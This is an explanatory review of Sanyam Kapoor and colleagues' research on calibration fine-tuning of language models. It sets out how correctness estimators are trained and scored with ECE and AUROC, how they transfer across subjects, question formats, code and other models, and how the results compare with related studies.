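# Sanyam Kapoor's findings on how calibration fine-tuning generalizes across subjects and models

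## How the uncertainty estimators are trained and scored

Calibration fine-tuning trains a language model to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Language models need extra training for this because the probabilities they compute while writing apply to strings of words, not claims. A model can phrase one medical diagnosis in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, and nobody can add them all up. Calibration fine-tuning avoids this sum by using many answers graded right or wrong to train the model to predict whether each one is right.

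Grades cost money, and nobody will collect them for every subject people ask a language model about. How useful the method is therefore depends on whether its estimates still hold when the subject, the form of the question or the model giving the answers differs from those used in training. Sanyam Kapoor and co-authors tested this in two papers in 2024. Kapoor was then a doctoral student in data science at New York University, advised by Andrew Gordon Wilson, and has worked as a research scientist at NVIDIA since July 2025, according to Kapoor's CV. *Calibration-Tuning*, a workshop paper by Kapoor, Nate Gruver and colleagues, introduced the method in March 2024. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), the fuller study, has Kapoor and Gruver as equal first authors and appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

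### From an answer to a probability

The target model gives the answers, and the estimator outputs the probability that each answer is correct. In the basic set-up, the estimator starts as a copy of the target model.

The target model first receives a question, usually after a few solved examples, and writes an answer by picking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. Then comes the grade. On a multiple-choice question a program compares the chosen option with the correct one. On an open-ended question, where the target model sees no options, a separate language model does the comparing. Question, answer and grade together make one graded example. The estimator reads the question and the answer, followed by a query asking whether the proposed answer is correct, with "i" standing for no and "ii" for yes. Kapoor and colleagues adapted this query from a 2022 paper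 by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They count only the probabilities of the two tokens "i" and "ii" and ignore the rest of the vocabulary, so that

P(correct) = p("ii") / (p("i") + p("ii")).

Training adjusts the estimator to lower the following loss:

loss = −log p(grade | prompt, question, answer, query) + κ · JSD(original model, tuned model).

The first term is small when the estimator assigned a high probability to the actual grade and large when it was confidently wrong. With natural logarithms, the term is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. If 70% of the answers of a certain kind are right and the estimator cannot tell them apart, its average loss is lowest when it outputs 0.7 for all of them. Minimizing the loss therefore favors calibrated estimates, at least on data like the training data.

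The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions p and q lie. It compares each of them with their average m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions whose value can change if they are swapped. The penalty compares the model's next-token predictions before and after tuning, over the tokens of the reference answer, and is zero if they are identical. The factor κ sets the penalty's weight, which was 1 in the workshop paper.

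### Calibration and ranking

Both papers score estimators by expected calibration error (ECE), and the NeurIPS paper also measures ranking with AUROC. ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 50% for an estimator that guesses and 100% for one that gives every correct answer a higher confidence than every wrong one.

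The two can diverge. Suppose an estimator judges 100 answers on one subject and 100 on a harder one, and assigns the same confidences to both sets.

| | Answers | Right, first subject | Right, harder subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Confidence 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| ECE | | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On the first subject, accuracy in the upper group is 45/60, or 0.75, which is 0.15 below the stated confidence. Accuracy in the lower group is 12/40, or 0.30, which matches the stated confidence. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The 57 correct and 43 wrong answers form 2,451 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,260 of these and ties in 1,011, so AUROC is (1,260 + 505.5) / 2,451 = 0.72. On the harder subject, the accuracies fall to 0.5 and 0.1 and ECE more than triples, but the accuracy gap between the two groups stays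 about the same. Ranking can therefore transfer to a new subject even when calibration does not. Ranking is enough for someone who only wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human checker, but anyone who acts on a stated "90%" also needs calibration.

Temperature scaling is a common fix for poor calibration. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. In the example, a temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.3 into 0.40, and ECE on the first subject drops from 0.09 to 0.04. AUROC does not change because the order of the answers stays the same. On the harder subject, the same temperature still leaves an ECE of 0.27.

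In the workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the answer probabilities of LLaMA-2 7B and tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects. ECE was 12.5% when they fitted the temperature on MMLU's own training questions. It was 31.0% when they fitted the temperature on other datasets, which is worse than the 22.7% without scaling. The NeurIPS paper also tests on MMLU but fits the temperature on the general training mixture, so its ECE figures already reflect the difficulty of applying a temperature to new data.

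### What each estimator may change

Kapoor and colleagues built three estimators that differ in how much training can change the language model. One, called Probe, leaves the model frozen. A small neural network predicts P(correct) from the activations of the model's last layer after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. The network can use only the information already in those activations.

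The second estimator, LoRA, keeps this small network but also lets training change the activations that feed it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and the paper's rank of 8, this means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA + Prompt uses the same added matrices but drops the separate network. The model answers the "i" or "ii" query in its own vocabulary, as described above, and can draw on what it learned in pre-training about the meaning of "correct". Comparing Probe with LoRA therefore measures the gain from changing the activations, and comparing LoRA with LoRA + Prompt measures what the wording adds. LoRA + Prompt performed best overall. Probe beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice MMLU but did much less well on the open-ended version.

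Adding the penalty to the loss reduced average ECE across six models from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC hardly changed, from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty mostly corrected the size of the probabilities and did little to improve their order. (The penalty is labeled "KL" in the results table, but according to the appendix it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence worked less well in either direction.) It is less clear why the penalty helps so much. Its stated purpose is to stop the model's answers from drifting, but the tuned model does not write the answers. The penalty plausibly works as ordinary regularization, keeping the estimator from fitting 20,000 examples so closely that its probabilities become extreme.

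The unmodified model still writes the answers, because the estimator learned from that model's answers and tuning changes what the model writes. In the workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues tested the effect of using the tuned model for both roles. With the original model answering and the tuned one judging, accuracy on MMLU was 49.3% and ECE was 12.1%. With the tuned model doing both, accuracy fell to 47.0% and ECE rose to 13.6%. Both measures got worse, though the differences are small and come from a single model. The paper's statement that calibration tuning leaves accuracy intact therefore depends on keeping the roles separate. This is easy to do, since the added LoRA matrices can be switched on and off. The *Model Card* for one of the released estimators describes this routine, disabling the adapter to generate the answer and then enabling it to generate the confidence.

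### The training data and how much of it is needed

For the NeurIPS paper, Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 examples from 16 public datasets and set aside 2,000 to fit the temperature. The datasets include school science questions (ARC), yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), mathematical word problems (MathQA) and several tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag and Winogrande. They don't include any programming tasks or MMLU, so every result on MMLU is a test on unfamiliar data, though many of the training questions, like MMLU's, concern science or the humanities.

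The six base models are the plain and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each graded example records whether a particular model got a question right, so each model needs its own training set. The authors' release page, Calibration Tuning, lists 12 training sets of roughly 18,000 to 20,500 examples each and 12 trained adapters, covering multiple-choice and open-ended versions for the six models.

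All six are small models from 2023. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) applies the same kind of training to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which again learns to answer yes or no about graded answers. An undated forum post from the AI developer Nous Research, *Do Language Models know what they know?*, describes a close variant that trained phi4-instruct on about 20,000 examples. Its preliminary results were "not substantially better than baselines", but the post gives too little detail to explain why they differ.

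To find out how many graded examples the method needs, Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators on progressively smaller sets, down to 200 examples, and scored them on open-ended MMLU. About 1,000 examples were enough for the estimators to beat both an untrained model asked the same correctness question and a much slower method that samples ten answers and checks how far they agree. More data continued to help, with smaller gains beyond about 5,000 examples, and the researchers consider 1,000 almost as valuable as 20,000. This matters where grading requires an expert, since a hospital, for example, could plausibly pay for 1,000 graded answers but hardly for 20,000.

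Later work on related methods has reported similar or smaller numbers of training examples. *ConfTuner* (2025) reports that its method, which trains a model to state its confidence in words, performed best with 2,000 examples. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), small predictors read a model's activations before it has solved the problem, and their performance levelled off after 300 to 400 examples. That last figure somewhat understates the data the method needs, because the predictors learned from a second probe that had itself used the full training set. They were also tested on questions from the same dataset they were trained on, whereas MMLU was new to Kapoor's estimators.

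### Grading open-ended answers

Multiple-choice answers can be graded unambiguously, but open-ended answers are harder to grade because a correct one can take many forms. Kapoor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers were equivalent. They instructed it to ignore formatting differences and to fail any reply that offered two different answers. A simple search for the reference answer inside the model's answer would fail "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and would pass a rambling reply that mentions the right name among several wrong ones.

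They checked this grader against human grades from some of the authors on five MMLU subjects. For each subject, they compared the accuracy that the grader and the humans assigned to LLaMA-2 13B-chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 for the text search and 4.5 for GPT-4, which they decided against to save time and money. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error ranged from 2.3 points in philosophy to 14.8 in both anatomy and elementary mathematics.

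This check can understate grading errors because it compares only totals. A grader that wrongly passes five answers and wrongly fails five others gets the right accuracy despite ten bad grades. The share of grades that differed from the human ones must therefore have averaged at least 8.7%. Grading errors also directly affect ECE. If a grader is nine points too lenient on a subject, an estimator that is perfectly calibrated against human judgement will have an ECE of at least nine points there.

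Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that grading errors unrelated to an estimator's confidence only pull its AUROC towards 50%, while errors correlated with its confidence can raise or lower the AUROC. They also compared seven automatic graders with human annotations of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed best with the humans and were least biased by answer length, which supports Kapoor's choice of method, though not necessarily this particular grader.

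Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found that grading errors tend to hurt the best estimators most. With a LLaMA 8B model on trivia questions, the top estimator had an AUROC of 0.92 under human grading and lost 0.11 on average under fairly good graders. This suggests that the open-ended AUROC figures in the NeurIPS paper could well be too low. But the seven estimators that Ilia and Aziz examined were not trained on graded answers. Kapoor's open-ended estimators were trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades and tested on answers it also graded, so they may have learned some of its grading habits and scored higher for matching them, which would bias the figures upwards. Human grades for a few hundred of the test answers would show which effect is larger. Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only 23% of those with automatic graders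 had checked them against human judgments.

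## Transfer to new subjects, question formats and tasks

An average over all of MMLU can hide failures on the subjects least like the training data, and it doesn't show what happens when the question format or the task changes. Kapoor and colleagues examined these cases separately in the NeurIPS paper.

### Subjects missing from the training data

MMLU's 57 subjects fall into four supercategories: STEM, humanities, social sciences and "other". Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the training mixture had much larger shares of STEM and humanities than MMLU and almost nothing from social sciences such as economics, government and sociology. LoRA + Prompt still did about equally well in all four supercategories.

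The training datasets have no such subject labels, so these shares are estimates. The researchers converted MMLU questions into text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), trained a linear classifier on ten questions per subject to tell the supercategories apart, and ran it on the training questions. They were therefore using a classifier trained on exam questions to sort very different material, such as HellaSwag's everyday scenes, into academic categories. BoolQ's questions come from web searches and include some on law and government, so the true share of social science is probably small but not zero.

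Kapoor's team used a single training mixture, so the even results do not show how much social-science examples would have helped. Measuring that would take a leave-one-category-out test, which would train one estimator on a mixture with social-science questions and another on an equally large mixture without them, then compare the two on social science. Right and wrong answers may be easier to tell apart in social science, which could mask a loss from the missing data. Although the estimator had no graded answers in these subjects, the base model's pre-training had presumably included plenty of economics and sociology.

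In the workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues compare LLaMA-2 7B's responses to the correctness query before and after calibration fine-tuning, using multiple-choice questions from 57 MMLU subjects. Average ECE fell from 15.3% to 12.1%, with improvements on 39 subjects. If tuning made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of improvement on some of the other 18 subjects is probably noise, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, divided among ten confidence groups. The share of answers that the estimator correctly classed as right or wrong rose from 53.0% to 64.0% on average, and it held steady or rose on 52 subjects.

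The same paper compares calibration fine-tuning with other ways of getting a confidence estimate from the same model, including temperature scaling. The table gives each method's ECE on multiple-choice MMLU.

| Source of the confidence | Data used to fit it | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | None | 22.7% |
| Answer probabilities with a temperature | MMLU training questions | 12.5% |
| Answer probabilities with a temperature | Training distribution, without MMLU | 31.0% |
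| Linear classifier on frozen last-layer activations | Held-out data | 20.3% |
| Correctness query, before calibration fine-tuning | None | 15.3% |
| Correctness query, after calibration fine-tuning | Training distribution, without MMLU | 12.1% |

Calibration fine-tuning thus did about as well without any MMLU questions as temperature scaling did with them. A temperature corrects only the average overconfidence on the data used to fit it. If the model answers those questions more accurately than MMLU questions, the correction will be wrong for MMLU, which probably explains the 31.0%. An estimator that takes each question and answer as input can lower its confidence where the answer looks doubtful.

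However, much of the gain came from just asking the model whether its answer was correct. Using this query instead of answer probabilities lowered ECE from 22.7% to 15.3% without training, and training lowered it another 3.2 points, to 12.1%. Kapoor's team had first trained the model to answer questions on some of the datasets and kept the rest for the graded examples used in calibration fine-tuning. When they used the same datasets for both steps, ECE was slightly higher, at 13.2%.

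### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, including the correct one, so the estimator can compare the proposed answer with the others. An open-ended question has no such list, and a wrong answer can take any form. To see whether this difference matters, Kapoor and colleagues used the six base models to train estimators on one format and test them on the other. The paper describes the estimators as fine-tuned on open-ended or multiple-choice MMLU, but its list of training data doesn't include MMLU, so this presumably refers to the two versions of the general mixture.

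LoRA + Prompt transferred in both directions between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, doing almost as well on the new format as on the one it had trained on. Fine-tuned estimators also often beat the zero-shot classifier, an untrained model asked the same correctness question, even though the researchers had fitted a temperature for it. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse. Probe, the small network on frozen activations, did not transfer well in this direction, but LoRA + Prompt trained only on multiple choice outperformed a Probe trained on open-ended answers.

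That last comparison is the most useful in practice, because multiple-choice answers are much easier to grade. An estimator trained on them can evidently work on open-ended answers too, provided training can change the model's activations. It is less certain why moving from multiple-choice to open-ended questions is harder. The estimator no longer has a list of options, and the rate of correct answers also changes, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a guess at an open question is hardly ever right.

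In the earlier workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 13B-chat only on multiple-choice questions, and its ECE on open-ended MMLU improved on 56 of the 57 subjects. This looks much better than the 39 subjects that improved on multiple choice, but that result came from a different model with a different starting point. The researchers also note that on some subjects the tuned model remained poor at classifying answers as right or wrong, at times slightly worse than before tuning. Its ECE improved on those subjects partly because its probabilities had become more cautious.

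Suppose a model gets 25% of a subject's open-ended answers right. An overconfident estimator that always outputs 0.8 has an ECE of 0.55, while one that always outputs 0.3 has an ECE of 0.05. Both have an AUROC of 50% because neither can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Improvement on 56 subjects is therefore good evidence that tuning reduces overconfidence on open-ended questions, but weaker evidence that it teaches the model which answers are wrong.

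Answer length could also have interfered with the transfer, because open-ended answers vary in length. The probability a language model assigns to a text shrinks as the text gets longer, so a confidence estimate that depended on this probability would penalize long answers. Kapoor and colleagues compared confidence with answer length in each MMLU subject and found no consistent relationship.

### Questions without an answer

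All the training questions have a reference answer, but people also ask language models questions that nobody can answer. Zhangyue Yin and colleagues built the SelfAware dataset in 2023 to study such questions, mixing ordinary questions with ones that have no known or definite answer. Kapoor and colleagues had models answer both kinds in the same way as open-ended MMLU questions and compared the confidences from LoRA + Prompt with those from the zero-shot classifier.

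LoRA + Prompt gave calibrated probabilities on the answerable questions and lower confidence than the zero-shot classifier on the unanswerable ones. This counts as transfer because the researchers had not trained the estimator to recognize unanswerable questions. They suggest that a system could decline to respond when confidence is low.

An estimator that is more cautious in general could also give lower confidence on unanswerable questions, but good calibration on the answerable ones shows that LoRA + Prompt was not simply too cautious everywhere. A system that has to decide when to decline most needs a single estimator that separates the two kinds of question well, which an AUROC for answerable against unanswerable questions would measure directly. The ideal confidence on unanswerable questions is also ambiguous. A reply that nobody knows the answer is arguably correct and deserves a high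 P(correct), whereas an invented answer deserves a low one.

### Programming problems

Code differs more from short factual answers than the other transfer tests do. Kapoor and colleagues used 62 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, all rated easy on LeetCode, a programming practice site. Three models wrote solutions in Python, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test case. The researchers fitted both the estimators and the temperatures on the general mixture, without using any code.

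| Model | Correct solutions | ECE, zero-shot classifier | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, zero-shot classifier | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

AUROC rose by about 19 to 23 points for all three models. ECE improved only for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two.

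The LLaMA-2 result is weak evidence about ranking, because an accuracy of 3.2% on 62 problems means only two correct solutions, each of which determines half of the AUROC. Moving one of them from the middle of the ranking to the top would raise AUROC by 25 points, more than the reported gain. The Mistral models solved more problems, 17 and 13, but these are still small numbers. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points for the AUROC of 85.1% and 17 points for the AUROC of 70.2%. Both Mistral models improved, and the gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

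The calibration failures are large. If the estimators were overconfident at every level, which is likely on a task this hard, then average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. LoRA + Prompt would then have given LLaMA-2 7B's solutions an average confidence of about 50% when 3% were correct, and Mistral 7B Instruct's about 77% when 21% were correct. Fitting a new temperature on code could not fix this, because it moves a confidence towards 50% but never past it. The correction would also have to shift all the scores downwards, and a modest number of graded programs might be enough to estimate the size of the shift. Without this shift, a programmer could use the estimates to decide which solutions to review first, but not as the probability that a solution is correct.

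Programming has a clear test of correctness, but some generative tasks have no correct answer. Kapoor and colleagues limit their method to fact-based questions and warn that its confidence estimates could mislead in such tasks.

### Whether frozen probes transfer between datasets

The NeurIPS paper recommends varied training data and training that changes the model's activations. Two 2026 studies are relevant to this advice, but both test probes on frozen models, not estimators trained with LoRA.

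Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied where language models represent correctness. They gave models questions paired with right and wrong answers from existing datasets, recorded the activations at the last token, and trained simple linear classifiers on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. For eight models, they trained a classifier on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions, and tested it on SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (checking factual claims). They also trained classifiers on several datasets together, leaving out the one used for testing. The table gives AUROC, with the last two columns averaged over the three test sets.

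| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on others | Trained on several datasets, tested on a held-out one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
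| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Classifiers that did well on their own dataset came close to guessing on others. Joint training recovered much of the loss in the five instruction-tuned models but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the results don't show which difference matters. The near-chance figures are less certain than the gains, because an appendix gives single-dataset results that average about 0.65 for Qwen2 1.5B, while the main table gives 0.53, though both are far below 0.85.

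Cho and colleagues attribute the failures to the direction a linear classifier learns. The classifier scores an answer by how far its activations lie along that direction, and a direction that separates right from wrong answers on one dataset may be useless on another. On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, classifiers trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is below chance, while classifiers trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 or more. The activations therefore contained the information, but along a different direction. The researchers left HaluEval out of the averages because its format differs so much, and including it would lower the transfer figures. On their account, varied training data helps because the classifier has to learn a direction that works on several datasets at once.

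*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that take only the question as input and estimate how often the model would answer it correctly over many attempts. The researchers measured the actual success rate by sampling 100 answers per question. The score is the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and measured success rates, so lower is better.

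Transfer between unlike domains could fail badly. A probe for the model gpt-oss-20b, trained on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, had a Brier score of 0.86 on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, where lower is better. Random confidences would have scored 0.30, and a probe trained on SimpleQA scored 0.03. The difference in the model's accuracy explains most of this failure, since gpt-oss-20b gets 96% of GSM8K right and 4% of SimpleQA. A probe that gave every SimpleQA question a confidence of 0.96 would score about 0.85. The GSM8K probe had evidently carried over the success rate of its training data, a more extreme form of the miscalibration in Kapoor's code test.

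Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well within a domain, especially mathematics. Their figures only partly support this, because a model's accuracy is often similar across datasets in the same domain. On the harder MATH problems, probes trained on GSM8K scored 0.050 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.068 for Qwen3-8B and 0.040 for gpt-oss-20b, the three models tested (lower is better). A rule that ignores the question and always outputs the model's GSM8K accuracy would score about 0.051, 0.097 and 0.015, based on the accuracies and random-baseline scores in the paper. The transferred probe clearly beat this rule only for Qwen3-8B.

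Mixed training helped less reliably in Yang's study than in Cho's. Yang's team trained probes on GSM8K together with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on the general exams MMLU and GPQA. For gpt-oss-20b, the mixed probe beat both single-dataset probes on both exams, with a Brier score of 0.082 on MMLU against their 0.107 and 0.133. For Qwen3-8B, it did worse than both single-dataset probes on each exam. Yang's mixture had only two datasets, compared with Kapoor's 16, and the Brier score also penalizes a wrong overall level of confidence, which Cho's AUROC ignores. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they support varied training data more clearly for ranking than for calibration.

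These studies offer less support for the claim that training must change the activations. Kapoor's Probe learned from all 16 datasets and still transferred poorly from multiple choice to open-ended questions, so varied training data alone was not enough. But it used only the model's last layer. Cho and colleagues found the clearest signal in the middle layers of the larger models, roughly half to three quarters of the way through, and Yang and colleagues got their best results by averaging over all layers. Cho's team also improved transfer by restricting a classifier to the five directions most related to correctness. For Qwen2 7B, this raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. A better-designed probe trained on Kapoor's mixture might therefore perform closer to LoRA + Prompt, but none of these studies made that comparison.

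Another competitor is the zero-shot classifier, which needs no training data and so avoids the problem of transfer. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B directly whether supplied answers were correct and obtained AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, slightly above the jointly trained probe's average of 0.91 on the same datasets. On TruthfulQA the AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing, because the model reproduces many of the misconceptions that the dataset tests for. Judging supplied answers may be easier than judging a model's own mistakes, so these results do not apply directly to Kapoor's setting. But they suggest that on ordinary questions a newer model can be a much stronger untrained baseline than the 2023 models in the NeurIPS paper.

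## Estimating the uncertainty of another model's answers

Kapoor's tests described so far applied each estimator to answers from the model it was built from. If an estimator works only on that model, every new model will need its own, and outsiders will be unable to build one for a model whose weights are secret. Otherwise, one good estimator can serve many models.

### Whether a model judges itself best

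Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge or only how hard a question is for any model. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pre-training data. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict, from a trivia question alone, whether it would answer correctly.

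The two models got many of the same questions right, so the researchers compared their confidence on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average confidence was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's was 47.7% and A's was 40.8%. However, each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, which could produce this difference without any self-knowledge.

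They therefore also trained each model to predict which questions the other would answer correctly. For predicting A's successes, starting from A or B gave nearly the same AUROC (0.8633 and 0.8631). For predicting B's successes, starting from B gave 0.8717 and from A 0.8460. They called these results "mixed but encouraging" and the effect small.

Kapoor and colleagues dispute Kadavath and colleagues' paper, which they read as suggesting that models are strongest when evaluating their own answers. The crossed experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Its task also differs from Kapoor's, since its models had no answer to evaluate. When Kadavath and colleagues did ask models to judge their own answers, they noted that the task is harder because models tend to find their own answers more plausible.

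### From borrowed confidence to trained estimators

In November 2023, users could not see the probabilities that GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 computed for their answers. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, instead estimated confidence using an open model. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B the same multiple-choice question and used the probability Llama 2 assigned to its own choice as the confidence in GPT-4's answer. This required no training, and Llama 2 was not given GPT-4's answer.

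The researchers compared borrowed confidence with the confidence GPT-4 stated when asked, using 12 datasets. Their main measure was the accuracy of the answers a system keeps, averaged over cutoffs that range from keeping only the most confident answers to keeping all of them. Borrowed confidence raised this average from 80.5% to 82.1% and did better on 9 of the 12 datasets. AUROC rose only slightly for GPT-4, from 0.65 to 0.66, but rose from 0.51 to 0.71 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's stated confidence was also a weak baseline because it was exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, which made it useless for ranking them. Using Llama 2's probabilities only to break such ties raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.69.

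Shrivastava and colleagues explain the result by noting that the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The correlation between the questions GPT-4 got right and those Llama 2 got right was 0.39 for the 70B version, which was the better source of confidence, and 0.19 for the 13B version. Llama 2's confidence therefore measures how hard a question is, and it cannot detect GPT-4's mistakes on questions that are easy for Llama 2. An estimator that takes GPT-4's answer as input might detect them.

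Kapoor and colleagues tested estimators of this kind on Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. Judging by the labels and caption of their chart, they trained each model on its own graded answers and on the other's, using both Probe and LoRA + Prompt. Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC on LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B had on its own. The chart shows the scores only as colors, so the size of the gap is unclear, and the researchers write in the caption only that Mistral models are "often" better. From this result and a test of general-purpose text embeddings, they concluded that the estimates are probably not specific to one model.

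Kapoor and colleagues propose using one strong open model to estimate the uncertainty of many others, including closed models that users can reach only through an API. A user would send the closed model questions with known answers, grade its replies and train the open model on the results. The open model could then judge each new reply without access to the closed model's weights, activations or probabilities. The user would need to check the open model again whenever the company updated the closed one, because the graded answers would come from the old version.

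The NeurIPS paper applies the procedure to a closed model once, in its study of how people use confidence scores. In each variant of the study, about 20 people answered 60 MMLU questions each with help from a language model. Some variants used GPT-3.5 answers collected for an earlier study, to which Kapoor's team added confidences from either a fine-tuned estimator or the untrained correctness query. The earlier study had selected the questions so that GPT-3.5 did well in biology, computer science and foreign policy and poorly in mathematics. Participants overwhelmingly accepted GPT-3.5's answers, so the team switched to Mistral 7B Instruct for the main study. For the GPT-3.5 variants, the team reports how accurately participants answered and how sensibly they relied on the model, but no ECE or AUROC for the confidences. These variants therefore show that the procedure can be applied to a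 closed model, but not how well it works.

### Separating self-knowledge from a stronger estimator

Mistral 7B is also the stronger model, and it solved far more of Kapoor's programming problems than LLaMA-2 7B did. A model that knows more can spot more wrong answers, whoever wrote them. If the two effects simply add up, the comparison measures

AUROC(Mistral on LLaMA) − AUROC(LLaMA on LLaMA) = Mistral's lead as an estimator − advantage of judging oneself.

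If Mistral's lead were five points and judging oneself were worth two, Mistral would still win by three. The result shows that any advantage of judging oneself is smaller than the gap between these two models, but it doesn't show that the advantage is zero. To isolate it, one needs all four combinations of two models A and B:

advantage of judging oneself = ½ [(A on A + B on B) − (A on B + B on A)].

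Each model appears once as estimator and once as target in both sums, so differences in strength cancel out. With Kadavath's figures, the advantage is 1.3 points of AUROC. Model B's lead as a starting point is also 1.3 points, so the two effects cancel on A's record and add up on B's, which explains the mixed results.

Hanqi Xiao and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with newer and larger models in *Generalized Correctness Models* (ICML 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct. In one version the estimator received the question and the full response, and in the other only the question. Hiding the response removes most of the benefit of knowing the right answer, because the estimator has no response to compare it with. The table gives AUROC.

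| Estimator | Llama's answers, shown | Llama's answers, hidden | Qwen's answers, shown | Qwen's answers, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.732 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did when the answers were shown, but about equally well when they were hidden. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. They conclude that the estimator's strength matters more than whether it is judging its own answers.

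The paper's headline results for the hidden-answer test are that Qwen predicts whether Llama's answers are correct with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama does so with 77.6%. These accuracies are weak evidence because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so an estimator that always predicted "correct" would do about as well. AUROC is more informative because that estimator would score only 0.5.

Applying the formula above to the paper's AUROCs gives a more detailed picture.

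| Models compared | Answers | Advantage of judging oneself, in AUROC points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Hidden | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Hidden | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Shown | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Shown | −1.4 |

Models may have a slight advantage in predicting their own success when answers are hidden, similar in size to the one in Kadavath's experiment. When answers are shown, they do slightly worse on their own, plausibly because a model that wrote a wrong answer will often still find it convincing, while another model judges it more independently. All these differences are small enough to be noise. The paper reports two accuracies for Llama3.1-8B predicting its own correctness with answers hidden, 69.4% and 67.7%, so separate training runs can evidently differ by a point or two.

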